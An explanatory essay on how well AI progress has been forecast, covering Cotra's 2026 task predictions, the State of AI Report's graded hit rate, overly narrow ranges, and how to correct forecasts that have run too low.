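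AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI's risks.

### Tasks at 80% and 20%

Cotra used a simpler format for predictions about 2026. In January she chose five subjects and named two tasks for each, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports the status of these tasks as of 13 August.

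| Subject | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' experience of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not done, but close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
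| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). If the successes were spread evenly over the year, about three would have come by mid-August, and AI had completed three or four. Her conclusion depends on her impression of how close AI was to completing the remaining tasks, and on mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her predictions.

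A task can seem clearly defined until someone almost completes it, as happened with the mathematics paper. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave conflicting assessments of the birthday party.

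This format lets readers eventually check the probabilities. If Cotra is well calibrated, AI should accomplish about four-fifths of the easier tasks and one-fifth of the harder ones. But with five of each per year, collecting 50 of each would take ten years, and the tasks come in related pairs. She noted that the two video tasks were probably too similar, because much of the difficulty of making a good ten-minute film is in making one coherent scene.

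### Ranges that are too narrow

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that people's 90% ranges for questions about AI were too narrow. Suppose someone gives 20 such ranges and only 14 contain the right answer, instead of about 18. If the ranges were calibrated and the questions independent, 14 or fewer would contain the right answer only about 1% of the time. If the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

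This method tests whether people know how uncertain they are, which a list of correct and incorrect predictions can't show. But a forecaster could pass the test by giving nine very wide ranges and one very narrow one, so the reviewer should also use a measure that rewards narrow ranges, such as the interval score. The reviewer should also record whether the answers fell above or below the ranges. If they fell on both sides equally often, the forecaster was overconfident but not biased in either direction.

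### Hits and misses without probabilities

The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report (2026) reports 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half. The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every verdict and do not edit the original wording.

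Since the predictions have no probabilities, nobody can tell whether the authors were well calibrated. A hit rate of 48% is excellent calibration if they thought each prediction had about a 48% chance, but too cautious if they thought each had a 20% chance. If they had given each one 70%, and partial successes counted as misses, their Brier score would have been 0.30, worse than saying 50% every time.

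The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because many of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well but say nothing useful. This is a fair point, but without an estimate of how often such events happen, readers can't judge how impressive the correct predictions are. Adding a probability to each prediction would solve both problems.

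The record is more useful for showing where the authors went wrong. In the predictions made up to 2024, they scored 75% on industry, 63% on research and only 38% on both geopolitics and investment, counting partial successes as half. Geopolitics and investment had just four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score by 25 points. Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2023, for example, the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

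### Should today's forecasts be higher?

If forecasters have usually underestimated AI, that may be reason to raise their current forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI's capabilities have surprised experts for more than a decade, and cites the contests on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The 2022 tournament and LEAP's early results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI. Random errors would have included overestimates too. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected the mistakes behind his earlier ones.

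The correction is easy to calculate. Suppose that events a group gave a 20% chance have happened 40% of the time. Going from 20% to 40% adds about 0.98 to the log odds. Adding the same amount to the group's other forecasts would raise 5% to 12% and 60% to 80%.

It is harder to know whether the correction will still be right next year. Many of the past underestimates came from two periods of rapid improvement, one after 2021 and one after 2024, so dozens of missed forecasts may amount to only a few independent observations. Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in response to new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. Someone who raised their forecasts again to allow for past caution could be counting the same evidence twice. But LEAP's members had seen a year of rapid progress when they forecast METR's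 measure in April 2026, and within three weeks AI had nearly reached their year-end figures.

The direction of the errors also depends on the subject. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament overestimated growth in computing power, and those in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about AI. A correction based on benchmarks would have made both forecasts worse. Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, such as AI taking over AI research, because she had chosen her tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

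For AGI, the historical record points in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most visible early predictions underestimated how hard it would be to reproduce human perception and common sense. It also says that experts tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter what year they are asked. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but that was still 24 years away. Nobody can use these forecasts to calculate a correction until AGI arrives or the forecast dates pass.

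*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that organisations and governments will be badly prepared if they rely on forecasts of AI progress that are too slow. This is a good reason to prepare for an outcome with a 20% chance, but it does not make the outcome more likely. If forecasters raise the probability to 40% to encourage preparation, readers who already allow for the harm of being unprepared will count that harm twice.

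A correction is easiest to justify for forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue over the next year or so, where errors have been frequent and new results arrive quickly. An organiser can first check whether the group's forecast is below the recent trend and, if it is, ask why. If a correction still seems necessary, the organiser can fit it to older questions, apply part of it and test it on newer ones. Suppose a group expects revenue to grow from $10 billion to $40 billion, which is two doublings, and past growth has been 1.5 times what the group expected, measured in doublings. The full correction gives three doublings, or $80 billion, and half the correction gives 2.5 doublings, or about $57 billion.

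Widening a group's range is sometimes a better correction than raising its forecast. Suppose a group expects a benchmark score of 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so it gives a 2% chance to a score above 80%. If its ranges have been too narrow by a factor of 1.6, the standard deviation should be 16 points, and the chance of a score above 80% rises to 11%. The chance of a score below 40% rises by the same amount, which is appropriate if the group's past errors were in both directions. If nearly all of them were underestimates, the organiser should raise the central forecast as well.
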